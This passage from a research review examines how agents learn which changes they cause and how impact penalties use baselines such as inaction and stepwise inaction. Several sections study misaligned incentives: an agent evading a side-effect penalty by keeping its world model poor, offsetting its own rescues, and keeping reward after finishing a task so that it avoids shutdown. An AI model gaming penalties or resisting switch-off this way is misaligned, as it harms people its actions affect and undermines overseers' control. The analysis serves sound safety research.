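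This is a good result for a real robot with a real camera, but the plain background contained no regular outside movement for the network to learn. The size of the error also did not reliably show the cause. In one trial, the arm moving alone produced an average error of 27.1, higher than the error in nine of the 20 trials with outside movement. A single threshold separating "self" from "other" would have misclassified either that trial or all nine trials with lower errors.

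### The incentive to predict poorly

When a robot cancels its motor noise, the noise disappears from its own data but still disturbs a person in the next room. *ANAVI* (2024) addresses this disturbance by training a model to predict how loud a robot's actions will be where a listener stands, so that the robot can adapt its behaviour. A comparator used to measure impact would have to keep track of the sounds that noise cancellation removes.

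Even then, the agent would track only the effects it predicts. Much of the damage that designers cannot list in advance will also be missing from the agent's model, so a comparator will attribute that damage to the outside world.

Suppose the designer penalises an agent only for damage that it predicted. Let $d$ be the size of the damage, $\beta$ the weight of the penalty and $c$ the cost of avoiding the damage. An agent that foresees the damage will either avoid it or pay for it, whichever is cheaper, and so loses $\min(c, \beta d)$. An agent that does not foresee it avoids this loss, although its poorer model may cost it some amount $k$ in task reward. Poor prediction pays whenever

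$$k < \min(c, \beta d).$$

In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, $c$ is 1 and $\beta d$ is 5, so a robot that predicts that the shortcut will break the vase takes the detour and earns 9 points. A robot whose model leaves out the far end of the box takes the shortcut, breaks the vase and earns 10.

This is a deduction from the rule, and an agent might not act on the incentive. One reason is that it needs a good model to do its task, which would make $k$ large. But the task does not require side effects, so a model can often omit them with little harm to the agent's performance. Wilkins and Stathis observe that reinforcement learning agents attend only to what matters for their reward, and under this rule the vase matters only if the agent predicts that it will fall.

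A stronger objection is that designers usually train a forward model to reduce its prediction error, separately from the reward, so the penalty does not train the model to predict less accurately. But the agent's policy still learns from the reward, which includes the penalty. Suppose a robot can take either of two equally short routes and will break a vase on each, but the model predicts only one of the breakages. The penalty will steer the robot towards the other vase. The agent's choices also determine what experience its model learns from, so if the agent rarely goes near the vases, the model may never learn about them. Using a separate model that the agent cannot influence would prevent this second problem, but the policy could still learn to favour actions whose effects that model fails to predict.

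The nearest experimental evidence comes from Ye's simulation. Ye measured how much knowing the network's action improved prediction by comparing the errors of two predictors, only one of which had access to the action. When Ye trained the policy directly to increase this advantage, the action became almost constant and the advantage fell to about zero. The constant action was still changing the signal, but the predictor without access to it had learned to treat the change as part of the background. When the network instead tried out several candidate actions at each step and chose the one for which the two predictions differed most, the advantage was 84%.

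The network was being trained to raise the measure, so this was a failure of training rather than an agent evading a penalty. But it shows that a prediction-based measure can give a steady effect a score of zero. A penalty based on such a measure would apply to a robot that turned a tap on and off, but might miss one that left it running all day.

If the designer also penalised unpredicted changes, the robot would no longer benefit from failing to predict them, but it would lose points for the gust of wind and again have a reason to shut the window.

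### What a causal inference would need

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues accept that theorists may never have meant a match to be enough by itself, but they object that researchers have credited robots with a sense of agency for learning to compare predictions with observations. In a rival theory, from Synofzik and colleagues, the comparator's output is one cue among several, which people weigh differently in different situations. In *The case for the comparator model*, Carruthers (2010) compares the two theories. In one experiment, participants drew a line with a hidden hand while a computer tilted the line they saw on a screen. They corrected for every tilt but could report only tilts of 15 degrees or more, and they did not feel that anyone else was controlling their hand. Carruthers replies that a comparator can use feedback the person is unaware of. Carruthers concedes that the comparator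 theory needs adjusting from case to case, but still prefers it because it is hard to say what evidence would count against the rival theory.

Adding cues is not enough to solve the problem for a machine. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues note that an agent can move, and sense that it is moving, just as something else makes a sound. The agent still has to work out whether its movement caused the sound. Pezzulo and colleagues likewise hold that to have a sense of agency, an agent must infer whether it or something external caused the outcome.

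Some researchers have built this inference into their models. *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (2021) proposes that when sensations from the body and from outside are correlated, a single cause, the self, explains them better than two separate causes. *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets* (2025) also treats attenuation as the result of an inference about causes. But correlation can mislead. If a robot times its steps by a clock, the ticks will be correlated with its movements even though the robot doesn't cause the ticks.

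Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause in the light of evidence, shows what is missing. Let $S$ mean that the robot caused a sound and $M$ that the sound matched its prediction. Then

$$P(S \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(M \mid S)\,P(S) + P(M \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}.$$

Suppose a robot makes half of the sounds in a room, and 90% of those match its predictions. If only 10% of the other sounds match, a match raises the probability that the robot caused the sound from 50% to 90%. If the other sounds come from a clock and 90% of them match too, the probability stays at 50%. A match is evidence that the robot caused a sound only if the match would have been less likely without the robot's action, so the robot has to estimate what it would have sensed without acting.

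Zaadnoordijk and colleagues list what an artificial agent would need to infer that it caused a change. It must have a model of its environment and of itself, represent the observed change and its match with the prediction in a form it can reason about, and be capable of causal reasoning. They also suggest testing for this ability with an experiment in which a ribbon ties an infant's limb to a hanging mobile. Infants move more when their movements shake the mobile, but computer simulations produced the same behaviour without a causal model, so disconnecting the ribbon is a more informative test. Among infants aged 3 to 4.5 months, the group whose brain activity showed a violated expectation after the disconnection also moved even more for a while, as if trying to get the effect back. Ideally, infants would also show surprise if the mobile moved while they were still. An experimenter could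 run both tests on a robot, by blocking the effect of its action and by producing the same effect while it is idle.

Estimating what would have happened without the action corrects the error about gravity, because the model predicts the same pull whether the robot moves or stands still. The error about the vase remains, because a model that leaves out the far end of the box predicts an unbroken vase in both cases, so the robot's estimated effect is zero. The robot can discover this mistake only if it treats the unexpected fall as a possible fault in its model. Wilkins and Stathis take this approach by modelling outside influences explicitly and treating any remaining error as model error to be reduced. The robot still could not tell from a single fall whether to add the far end of the box or the draught from the window to its model. To find out, it would need to see what happens when it turns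 with the box on a still day, and when the wind blows while it stands idle.

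## How an artificial agent can learn its own effects

Programmers wrote down the effects of actions for early artificial intelligence programs, so the programs did not have to learn them. In the situation calculus, a logical language from the 1960s, a program could use a description of the current situation to deduce what would be true after an action. Wilkins and Stathis point out that the programmer had already separated the action's effects from everything else. Such rules are much harder to write for camera images, because one turn of a robot's head changes almost every pixel. The agent then has to learn its effects from experience, where they are mixed with other changes.

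### Learning by doing nothing

Wilkins and Stathis propose that the agent should sometimes do nothing. Any change that follows must then have another cause, so the agent can learn what its surroundings do by themselves and subtract this from what happens when it acts. Let $x$ be the current observation, $X'(a)$ the next observation if the agent takes action $a$, and $\varnothing$ the null action. The agent's own effect on what it observes is

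$$\delta(a \mid x) = E[X'(a) \mid x] - E[X'(\varnothing) \mid x],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen next. A comparator subtracts a prediction from an observation, whereas this formula subtracts one prediction from another. A ticking clock appears in both predictions and cancels out, however regular it is.

Wilkins and Stathis illustrate the formula with a small causal model. An agent at position $Y$ either tries to step forward ($A = 1$) or stays put ($A = 0$). The space ahead is free ($Z = 1$) or blocked ($Z = 0$), and the next position is

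$$Y' = A \cdot Z + Y.$$

Compared with staying put, stepping forward changes the agent's position by 1 if the space is free and by 0 if it is blocked. Chance alone decides whether the space will be free at the next moment, so the agent's effect on $Z$ is 0 in both cases. The agent has to condition on the observation to get these answers. Suppose the space is free 70% of the time. The average effect of stepping forward is then 0.7, which is wrong for every individual step. Wilkins and Stathis call the average "essentially useless" when effects vary this much.

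The agent does not know the causal model, so it trains a neural network $f$ that takes in an observation and an action and outputs the expected change in the observation.

1. The agent observes $x$, takes an action $a$ and observes $x'$. The total change is $x' - x$.
2. The network estimates the outside change as $f(x, \varnothing)$.
3. The network estimates the agent's own effect as $f(x, a) - f(x, \varnothing)$.
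4. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the sum of these two estimates and the total change.

The two estimates always add up to $f(x, a)$, so the network learns to predict only the total change, like any other forward model. The separation depends entirely on the occasions when the agent did nothing, because training compares $f(x, \varnothing)$ with a real outcome only then. For all other occasions, the network extrapolates from these. An agent that always acted could learn to predict a 13-degree shift of its camera image perfectly, but it could not tell from its data whether to split the shift into 10 and 3 degrees or 13 and 0.

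### What the method assumes

One assumption, which statisticians call parallel trends, is that the outside world contributes the same change whatever the agent does. This assumption fails if, for example, a robot carries a box past an open window and the box shields a sheet of paper from a gust that would have blown it 5 centimetres. The paper does not move, so the formula gives an outside change of +5 and an own effect of −5. The −5 is correct as a comparison with the robot standing still, because the robot kept the paper in place. But the wind never moved the paper, so reading the two numbers as a record of events would wrongly suggest that the gust moved it and the robot moved it back.

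Another assumption is that there is no hidden confounding, meaning that nothing missing from the observation influences both the agent's choice and what happens next. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) describes a failure of this kind, which it calls the "schedule trap". In its toy system, a schedule fixes the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. If a modeller mistakes the schedule for the agent's action, the agent seems to have complete control over its surroundings. A learned effect can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a factory robot waves at every shift change, when the lights also come on, but its observation does not include the time. In its data, the lights come on when it waves and never when it is still, so the network learns that waving turns on the lights.

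Wilkins and Stathis exclude such cases by assuming that the agent chooses its action from the current observation alone. They acknowledge that an agent's beliefs, which come from earlier observations, can break this assumption. The assumption is therefore doubtful for any agent with a memory. Random actions would solve the problem. If the robot tossed a coin to decide when to wave, it would soon wave in the dark and find that nothing happened. In a room full of vases, though, random actions could cause the damage that the designer wants to prevent.

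The method also assumes that an action's effect stays the same over time, which is false if the robot's motors wear out. And the agent must have some chance of taking every action, including the null action, in each kind of situation. A self-driving car cannot safely meet this requirement on a motorway, because it would sometimes have to do nothing.

### A cart, a chicken and a rotating platform

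Wilkins and Stathis tested the method in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole by pushing itself left or right, and the null action applies no force. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The network attributed the immediate changes in velocity to the push, and the constant pull of gravity to the outside world. This separation was the most important correction to make, because the walking robot RunBot had absorbed gravity into its forward model.

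In the Atari game Freeway, the agent controls a chicken crossing a busy road and observes only the screen. Without labels marking which pixels were the chicken, the network produced an image of the agent's own effects that showed the chicken's movement and an image of outside effects that showed the cars.

The third environment imitates the experiments in which researchers turned monkeys on a platform. The agent turns its view left or right in a three-dimensional scene while the platform beneath it also turns at random. When the agent and the platform turned in opposite directions, their movements cancelled out and the view hardly changed, but the network still recovered both. This case is hard for any method that starts by looking for visible change. Wilkins and Stathis made the task easier by having the platform's colour indicate which way it would turn next, which they compare to hearing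 the whirr of its motor.

The paper presents these results as graphs and images, which show a convincing separation but make it hard to judge the size of the errors. All the environments also have a natural null action, and the tests cover only an action's effect on the next observation.

### Comparing with a normal world

Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, use a different reference. They first consider counting a change as the agent's if another action would have led to a different result. This test credits the agent with far too much. An agent standing still beside a box would count as controlling the box's position at every moment, because it could have pushed the box.

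People seem to judge causes more selectively. If lightning strikes a tree and starts a forest fire, they blame the lightning and not the oxygen in the air, because oxygen is normally there. Corcoll and colleagues therefore compare what happened with what would normally happen, and define normal as the average over all the actions the agent could have taken. If $e(a)$ is the change in the observation after action $a$, the change that the agent controlled is

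$$c(a) = e(a) - E_{\tilde a}[e(\tilde a)],$$

where $\tilde a$ ranges over the available actions. Reinforcement learning already uses a quantity of the same form, the advantage, which is the reward an agent can expect after a given action minus the reward it can expect on average. Corcoll and colleagues apply the same comparison to changes in the world.

Their Controlled Effect Network takes in an image of the environment and the agent's action, and outputs two images of change. It has two branches. The normal branch has no access to the action and produces an estimate $\hat e_n$ of the normal change. The controlled branch does have access to the action and produces an estimate $\hat e_c$ of the change the agent controlled. Training minimises

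$$L = \text{MSE}(\hat e_c + \hat e_n,\; e) + \alpha\, \text{MSE}(\hat e_n,\; e),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

With the first term alone, the controlled branch could predict the whole change and the normal branch could contribute nothing. The second term trains the normal branch to predict as much of the change as it can without knowing the action. Because the average minimises squared error, the normal branch learns the average change over the actions in the training data, and the controlled branch has to supply the rest. No one needs to label which changes the agent caused or designate a null action.

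The average depends on how the agent behaved during data collection. Suppose it moved one square to the right nine times out of ten and otherwise stood still. The average change in position would be 0.9, so moving right would count as an effect of only 0.1 and standing still as an effect of −0.9. Corcoll and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend collecting data with a random policy. They used 500,000 random steps for each of their main tests.

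They tested the network in three small grid worlds and in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. After training, they kept only the pixels that the network attributed to the agent and checked how well a classifier could use them to identify what had changed. They scored the classifier with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. In a world with a randomly moving spider, the score was 1.0 for the agent's own movement and 0.35 for the spider's, which should be low because the agent doesn't control the spider. In a world where buttons switch on distant lights, the score for the lights was 0.93. The score for boxes that the agent pushed averaged 0.78, but with a spread of 0.37. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score for the agent was 0.66, although the network's mistakes in that game were mostly pixels close to the right object.

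The comparison method in these tests tries to guess the agent's action from two successive images, and treats the parts of the image it relied on as controlled by the agent. It guessed the action correctly about 88% of the time, but scored only between 0.28 and 0.47 at identifying what the agent controlled. Corcoll and colleagues' suggested explanation is that when an agent moves right and pushes a box, its new position is enough to reveal the action, so the method can ignore the box. For the same reason, the method could ignore a vase that the agent broke.

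Corcoll and colleagues wanted agents to have more effects on their surroundings, the opposite of an impact penalty's purpose. When they rewarded an agent for new effects that their network identified, the agent learned to push several boxes into place, whereas an agent using action-guessing learned to place only one.

### The bomb and the null action

The two research groups disagree about whether doing nothing is a neutral reference. Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is not, because an agent that does nothing while an enemy approaches affects its own survival. The 2021 paper replaces the enemy with a bomb, whose explosion reduces the agent's health if it stays put or moves left, but not if it moves right. Measured against doing nothing, an agent that stays put has no effect on its health, even though it could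 easily have escaped. Corcoll and colleagues want to attribute the injury to the agent, but not the explosion, which happens whatever the agent does.

Wilkins and Stathis call this objection "a conceptual oversight". They accept that the agent's health falls when it does nothing, but they attribute the fall to the environment. By their definition, the null action has no effects, which makes it possible to measure the effects of the other actions.

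Suppose the explosion reduces health by 1 point. The table shows the change in health attributed to the agent under each reference. In the five-action rows, the agent can also move up or down, and either move takes it out of range.

| Reference | Staying put or moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | +1 |
| Average of three actions | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| Average of five actions | −0.6 | +0.4 |
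| Most common outcome of five actions | −1 | 0 |

The last row uses the rule from Corcoll and Vicente's earlier paper, which treats the most common outcome as normal. Under this rule, the agent that stays in the bomb example is responsible for its injury, while the agent that leaves has merely avoided one. This is the result Corcoll and colleagues want, and the averages only partly produce it.

In every row, moving right scores exactly 1 point higher than staying. Switching between the four references adds the same amount to every action's score, so it doesn't change which action is better for the agent's health or by how much. It does change which action counts as having no effect, which matters for assigning blame or penalising the size of an effect, but not for an agent whose only goal is to protect its health.

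Corcoll and colleagues have a good case about blame. People hold each other responsible for failing to act when acting would have been easy, but a null reference always assigns zero to the agent that did nothing. Wilkins and Stathis can reply that their method still shows the missed opportunity as the +1 for moving right. Someone judging an omission can look at what the other actions would have achieved.

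The table also shows a problem with the normal world. When the agent gains two more ways to escape, its share of the blame for staying rises from 0.33 to 0.6, although the bomb is the same and the agent could already have escaped. The average also gives inaction odd effects. If one of five actions pushes a box forward by one square, the box's normal movement is 0.2 squares, so an agent that stands still has an effect of −0.2 on a box it never touched. Corcoll and colleagues removed small values like this in their tests with a threshold. They also say that a fixed rule for what is normal is far from ideal, because what people consider normal depends on the context.

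Where a harmless null action exists, it seems the better reference for measuring what an action changed, because its meaning doesn't depend on which alternatives are listed. But Wilkins and Stathis define doing nothing as having no impact, so a score of zero on their measure doesn't show that the agent behaved well.

### Predicting with and without the action

Ye's simulation, which the previous section used as evidence about incentives, measures an agent's influence without a null action or a normal world. Only one of its two predictors receives the agent's current action, and Ye calls the difference in their squared errors agency gain:

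$$\mathcal{A} = \lVert o - \hat o_{\text{world}} \rVert^2 - \lVert o - \hat o_{\text{self}} \rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is the next observation, $\hat o_{\text{self}}$ is the prediction made with the action and $\hat o_{\text{world}}$ the prediction made without it.

Ye's agent is a recurrent neural network with 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. It receives four noisy wave-like signals and adds twice the value of its action to one of them. For the first 100,000 steps, the actions were random while the predictors learned. The predictors then trained for 60,000 steps at a lower learning rate, and in a final 60,000 steps the network learned to choose its own actions. By the end, knowing the action removed 80.7% of the prediction error in a representative run. With a chaotic signal in place of the waves, the figure was 99.5%, though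 Ye attributes the higher figure to the signal's smaller size relative to the action.

Agency gain does not measure the same thing as the formula of Wilkins and Stathis. Suppose the action $a$ adds $\gamma a$ to the observation, and both predictors are as good as their information allows. The predictor without the action has to use its best guess, $\hat a$, so on average

$$\mathcal{A} = \gamma^2\, E[(a - \hat a)^2].$$

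With $\gamma = 2$, an agent that switches at random between actions of 1 and −1 has an agency gain of 4, while one that always chooses 1 has an agency gain of 0. Yet each of these actions changes the observation by 2 compared with doing nothing. Agency gain therefore measures how much of the agent's influence an onlooker could not have predicted.

Ye also tested whether the better predictor depended on the action by replacing its action input with zero while the real action continued to affect the signal. The prediction error became 17 times as large. However, this test can be misleading. In runs where the action had become constant, the error rose about 140-fold even though the agency gain was near zero, because the predictor's output had come to depend on that constant value.

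The comparison only works if the two predictors have different information. *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information* describes a similar pair of predictors, and *Appendix A. Mathematical closure of agency definability* shows that the expected difference is zero when both know the motor command or neither does. In either case, the comparison can't show whether the action mattered, however accurate the predictors are.

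### The encoding gap

A network's predictions can account for its own actions even when its internal state holds no readable record that it acted. Ye calls this the encoding gap. The evidence is the 12.3% detection rate described earlier, which was measured over the 50 steps after the network stopped acting.

Ye tried several explanations. If the signal had been too faint, making the action's effect stronger should have helped, but a 1.5-fold increase raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points. If the classifier had been too simple, a more complex one should have done better, but it detected only 1.4%. Slow running averages of the internal state reached at most 34%. The trace of recent actions described earlier worked best. Ye calculated it as

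$$\tau_t = 0.95\,\tau_{t-1} + 0.05\,|a_t|.$$

The trace rises while the network acts and then halves about every 14 steps. It made past action much easier to detect but barely changed the agency gain. Knowing the action removed 80.7% of the error with the trace and 81.1% without it. The network could therefore predict its effects about as well without a usable memory of having acted as with one.

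The trace stores only the size of the action, so even this network's record would show that it had recently acted, but not what it had done. A designer cannot assume that an agent contains information about which changes it made just because it predicts well.

Ye trained two networks to record whether they were currently acting. One chose its actions from its own internal state, and the other received random actions with matching statistics. After the training signal stopped, the first network's record was still 94.9% accurate, but the second's fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that the record persists only while it helps the network predict.

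An agent that detects an effect also does not necessarily learn from it. In *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, Han (2026) rebuilt Ye's pair of predictors in another small agent, for which one tempting action caused delayed harm. Han compared a version that only measured its agency gain with one that also used the measurement to decide which experiences should change its long-term behaviour. The agency gain was about 0.83 in both. Both versions avoided the harmful action while they could use their memories of individual events. After Han erased those memories, the version that used the measurement still avoided the action in every run, while the version that only measured avoided it in none. In a harder task with 24-dimensional observations, the avoidance rates were 74% and 0%, respectively.

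These are very simple worlds. Ye's network could not identify another agent as the source of a change, and attempts to train it to choose actions in a two-dimensional grid failed.

### Larger world models

Recent work tries to make a similar separation in world models, which are learned forward models that an agent uses to plan. Many world models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how those numbers will change. If the latent state mixes the agent's movement with everything else, the agent can mistake a passing car for progress towards its goal.

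*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits the latent state into a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64. One network predicts the controllable part from its previous value and the action, and another predicts the uncontrollable part without the action. Training also rewards the model if a third network can infer the action from changes in the controllable part, and penalises it if a fourth can infer the action from changes in the uncontrollable part.

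Byrd and colleagues tested the model by adding coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image. With two rectangles, an agent using CF-JEPA moved a simulated two-jointed arm to a goal in 48% of attempts, compared with 10% and 7% for two similar models without the split. Without rectangles, its success rate was 61%, lower than the 86% for the better of the other two. In a test with a more realistic simulated robot arm and 16 rectangles, the agent using CF-JEPA brought a cube to within 2 centimetres of its target in 35% of attempts, compared with 22% and 21% for the other two.

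Byrd and colleagues' main assumption is that the uncontrollable part of the world never affects the controllable part. The rectangles fit this assumption because they could not touch the arm. Byrd and colleagues note that a person working next to the robot would break it. A vase would also break it, because the vase seems to belong to the controllable part, which the robot can move, but the draught can move it too. CF-JEPA sorts things into two groups, whereas an impact measure has to divide the changes in a single thing between two causes. Wilkins and Stathis's formula does this when it separates the effects of the push and gravity on one cart's motion.

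Relying on action prediction is another weakness. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* that training latent states to reveal the action helps those states keep information relevant to control when scenes vary in appearance. But if the robot's arm already reveals the action, the training adds no pressure on the model to represent what the arm knocked over. Corcoll and colleagues found this difficulty with the pushed box.

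*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes FactorWorld, a system that comes closer to a controlled experiment. For each scene, the researchers recorded four paths of the agent and four paths of the other moving objects, and rendered all 16 combinations. They could then change the agent's movement while everything else stayed the same, and the reverse. The model is trained to keep its representation of the agent the same when only the other objects' paths change, and its representation of the other objects the same when only the agent's path changes. This method provides the alternative outcomes that can't be observed in real life, but it requires a simulator that can replay a scene exactly. The training also uses labels for where things are and how they move.

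For each representation, the researchers divided how much it changed when only the other party moved differently by how much it changed when its own subject did, so a lower ratio is better. For outside objects, the ratio fell from 1.21 to 0.15 in a simple grid world. In the driving simulators, it fell from 30.6 to 10.7 in MetaDrive and from 7.4 to 6.5 in CARLA. Both final ratios are above 1, so the representation of the traffic still depended more on the agent's driving than on the traffic itself. Planning accordingly improved only slightly. Success rose from 78.8% to 82.4% in the grid world and from 97.6% to 98.0% in CARLA, and stayed at 99.3% in MetaDrive.

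Driving simulators are a considerably harder test than a chicken crossing a road, but the other cars in these tests followed preset controls and did not react to the agent. On a real road, another driver may brake because the agent has cut in, and a person in an office may move the vase because they see the robot coming. The agent partly causes these changes, and the tests include none of them. Neither CF-JEPA nor FactorWorld has yet been shown to separate an agent's effects from other changes on a physical robot.

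An agent's success at a task is also poor evidence that its model correctly predicts the agent's effects. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that agents can earn high rewards even when their models' predictions go wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one agent that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with its predictions alone, its performance on two simple balancing tasks dropped sharply. The removed parts had been compensating for the poor predictions. They would not correct an estimate of the agent's own effect, which is simply the difference between two such predictions.

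## Penalising an agent only for the changes it causes

A designer who can estimate an agent's own effects can subtract a penalty for them from its reward. With the impact penalty from the first section, the agent receives the task reward minus $\beta \cdot d$, where $d$ is the deviation of the actual state from the baseline state and $\beta$ is a weight. The deviation $d$ does not depend on what caused it. If a draught knocks over the vase, the robot avoids a penalty only if the vase is also broken in the baseline state. The baseline therefore has to include the changes that the agent did not cause.

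In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) explains that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* likewise distinguishes a baseline for measuring impact from a standard for judging an agent's performance.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which is the room as it was when the designer switched the robot on. The inaction baseline is the state the room would be in now if the robot had done nothing since then. Krakovna and colleagues define inaction as choosing the null action at every step, while Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier defined it as the agent never being switched on. These two versions can differ, as Lindner and colleagues note, because an agent's presence can affect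 its surroundings. For example, a robot parked in a doorway gets in people's way even if it never moves.

The stepwise inaction baseline, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), is the state that would follow if the agent took the null action after acting as it did until now.

Suppose one conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and another carries a vase to the end of the belt, where it will fall and break. Both objects are one step from the end. A robot earns 50 points for taking the vase off its belt and nothing for touching the dish. Krakovna and colleagues simulated versions of both cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot also loses 1 point at each of the next ten steps if the object is whole in one of the two states, actual or baseline, but gone in the other.

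| What the robot does | Points lost: starting state | Points lost: inaction | Points lost: stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dish for the person | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the dish off the belt | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Takes the vase off the belt and leaves it there | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back to break | 9 | 1 | 2 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot loses 10 points for letting the person eat the sushi and none for taking the dish away, which encourages it to interfere. The inaction baseline corrects this because the person would also eat the sushi if the robot did nothing.

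In that world, however, the vase breaks, so a robot that rescues the vase and then leaves it alone loses a point at every step and finishes with 40. It would finish with 49 if it collected its 50 points and then put the vase back to break. Undoing the rescue in this way is called offsetting.

The stepwise baseline favours the desired behaviour in both cases. The robot loses 1 point when it takes the vase off the belt, because the null action would have let the vase break. From then on, the null action would leave the vase where it is, so the robot loses nothing more by leaving it there. If the robot put the vase back, it would lose another point for breaking a vase that would otherwise stay whole.

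Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline depends on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged the world as they wanted. The inaction baseline assumes that things would have turned out well without the agent. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging their surroundings in response to the agent's actions.

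### The same comparison as the learned own effect

The stepwise baseline compares the result of an action with the result of doing nothing (the null action) from the same state. Wilkins and Stathis trained their network to estimate this same difference for everything the agent observes. An impact penalty usually needs only the size of the difference, or only differences in the harmful direction, and adds these up across many features of the state, weighted by how much each matters. A forward model that can predict the result of the null action could therefore supply the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues instead predicted that result with a perfect model of each gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, but no such model exists for a real room.

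The designer can use a learned model in two ways. One is to compare what happened with the model's prediction for the null action. This penalises the robot for the vase that the far end of the box swept off the table, because the model predicted that the vase would stay intact and the robot found it broken. But it also penalises the robot for the effects of every gust the model didn't predict, which again gives the robot a reason to shut the window.

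The other way is to compare two predictions, one for the chosen action and one for the null action. The unpredicted gust is then missing from both, so the robot isn't penalised for it. But the robot also escapes a penalty for the broken vase, which is missing from both predictions too (see the earlier discussion of incomplete models). The designer has to choose between over-attribution and under-attribution wherever the model is incomplete.

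Random events can also lead to wrong penalties. Suppose a draught has a 10% chance of toppling the vase at this step, whatever the robot does. If the designer simulates the action and the null action once each, with separate random draws, the vase falls in exactly one of the two simulations 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$), and the robot loses points for the draught. Comparing the probabilities instead gives a deviation of zero, because both are 10%. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities for this reason, following Armstrong and Levinstein, although in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did so.

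The model must also be accurate in the states the agent reaches by acting. A robot seldom stands idle halfway through a turn with a long box in its arms, so it may have little experience of what the null action does there.

### Effects that arrive later

Suppose the robot puts a vase on a moving belt, and the vase will fall off the end three steps later. When the robot lets go, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline. When the vase breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase, because the vase would have broken whatever the robot did at that last step. A penalty that counts only breakages therefore never penalises the robot for breaking the vase.

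The usual repair is an inaction rollout. The designer uses a model to continue both branches into the future with the agent doing nothing, and compares the futures. In the branch where the robot put the vase on the belt, the vase breaks after three steps. In the branch where it took the null action instead, the vase stays in its hands. Krakovna and colleagues compare the branches at every future step, giving later steps less weight. If $V(s)$ is 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken, the value of a branch is

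$$RV = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps into the rollout and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the vase breaks after $K$ steps in one branch and never in the other, the two values differ by $\gamma^K$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a breakage after 3 steps counts for 0.97 of an immediate one, a breakage after 100 steps for 0.37, and a breakage after 1,000 steps for almost nothing. Turner and colleagues compare the branches at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after it.

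Rollouts demand much more of the model than a one-step comparison, which needs only one prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing. A rollout feeds each prediction into the next, so errors can build up, and as noted earlier, learned world models can go wrong within a few steps. The model may also have to predict how people will react. But Vika points out that inaction rollouts need only a partial model, because the agent takes the null action throughout.

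Taking the null action throughout can also mislead. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent takes off but does nothing to prepare for its landing, so a safe jump looks like a fall. They suggest continuing the action branch with the agent's own policy, but this requires a model of everything the agent might do.

Even an accurate rollout gives an agent no reason to undo a delayed effect. Suppose the robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. With rollouts, the robot loses points for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the stepwise baseline includes the vase breaking, so closing the door does not recover the lost points. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, the robot loses more points for closing the door, because doing so saves a vase that would otherwise break.

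Vika describes a more serious case, in which a car accelerates towards its destination while a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along the road. The agent loses points for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake, and the agent probably loses more points if it does.

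Braking and closing the door are both forms of offsetting that the designer wants. Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that it rewards the agent for as long as the task stays done. In the vase example, suppose the robot earns 2 points for every step the vase is safe, instead of 50 at once. Leaving the vase off the belt for ten steps now earns 20 points and incurs a penalty of 10. Putting it back after one step earns 2 points and incurs a penalty of 1, so the robot scores higher by leaving the vase off the belt than by offsetting.

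Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear point at which they are done. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. The researchers suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, to protect the consequences of the finished task while allowing the agent to undo everything else. The robot could then close the door but not put the vase back. Someone would have to supply the graph, though, and the method works only for tasks with a definite goal state. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

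### How far apart two states are

The examples so far counted broken vases, but a general penalty needs a measure that works without a list of fragile objects. One approach is to count irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. With $\gamma_r = 1$, only whether the agent can get there matters, not how long it takes.

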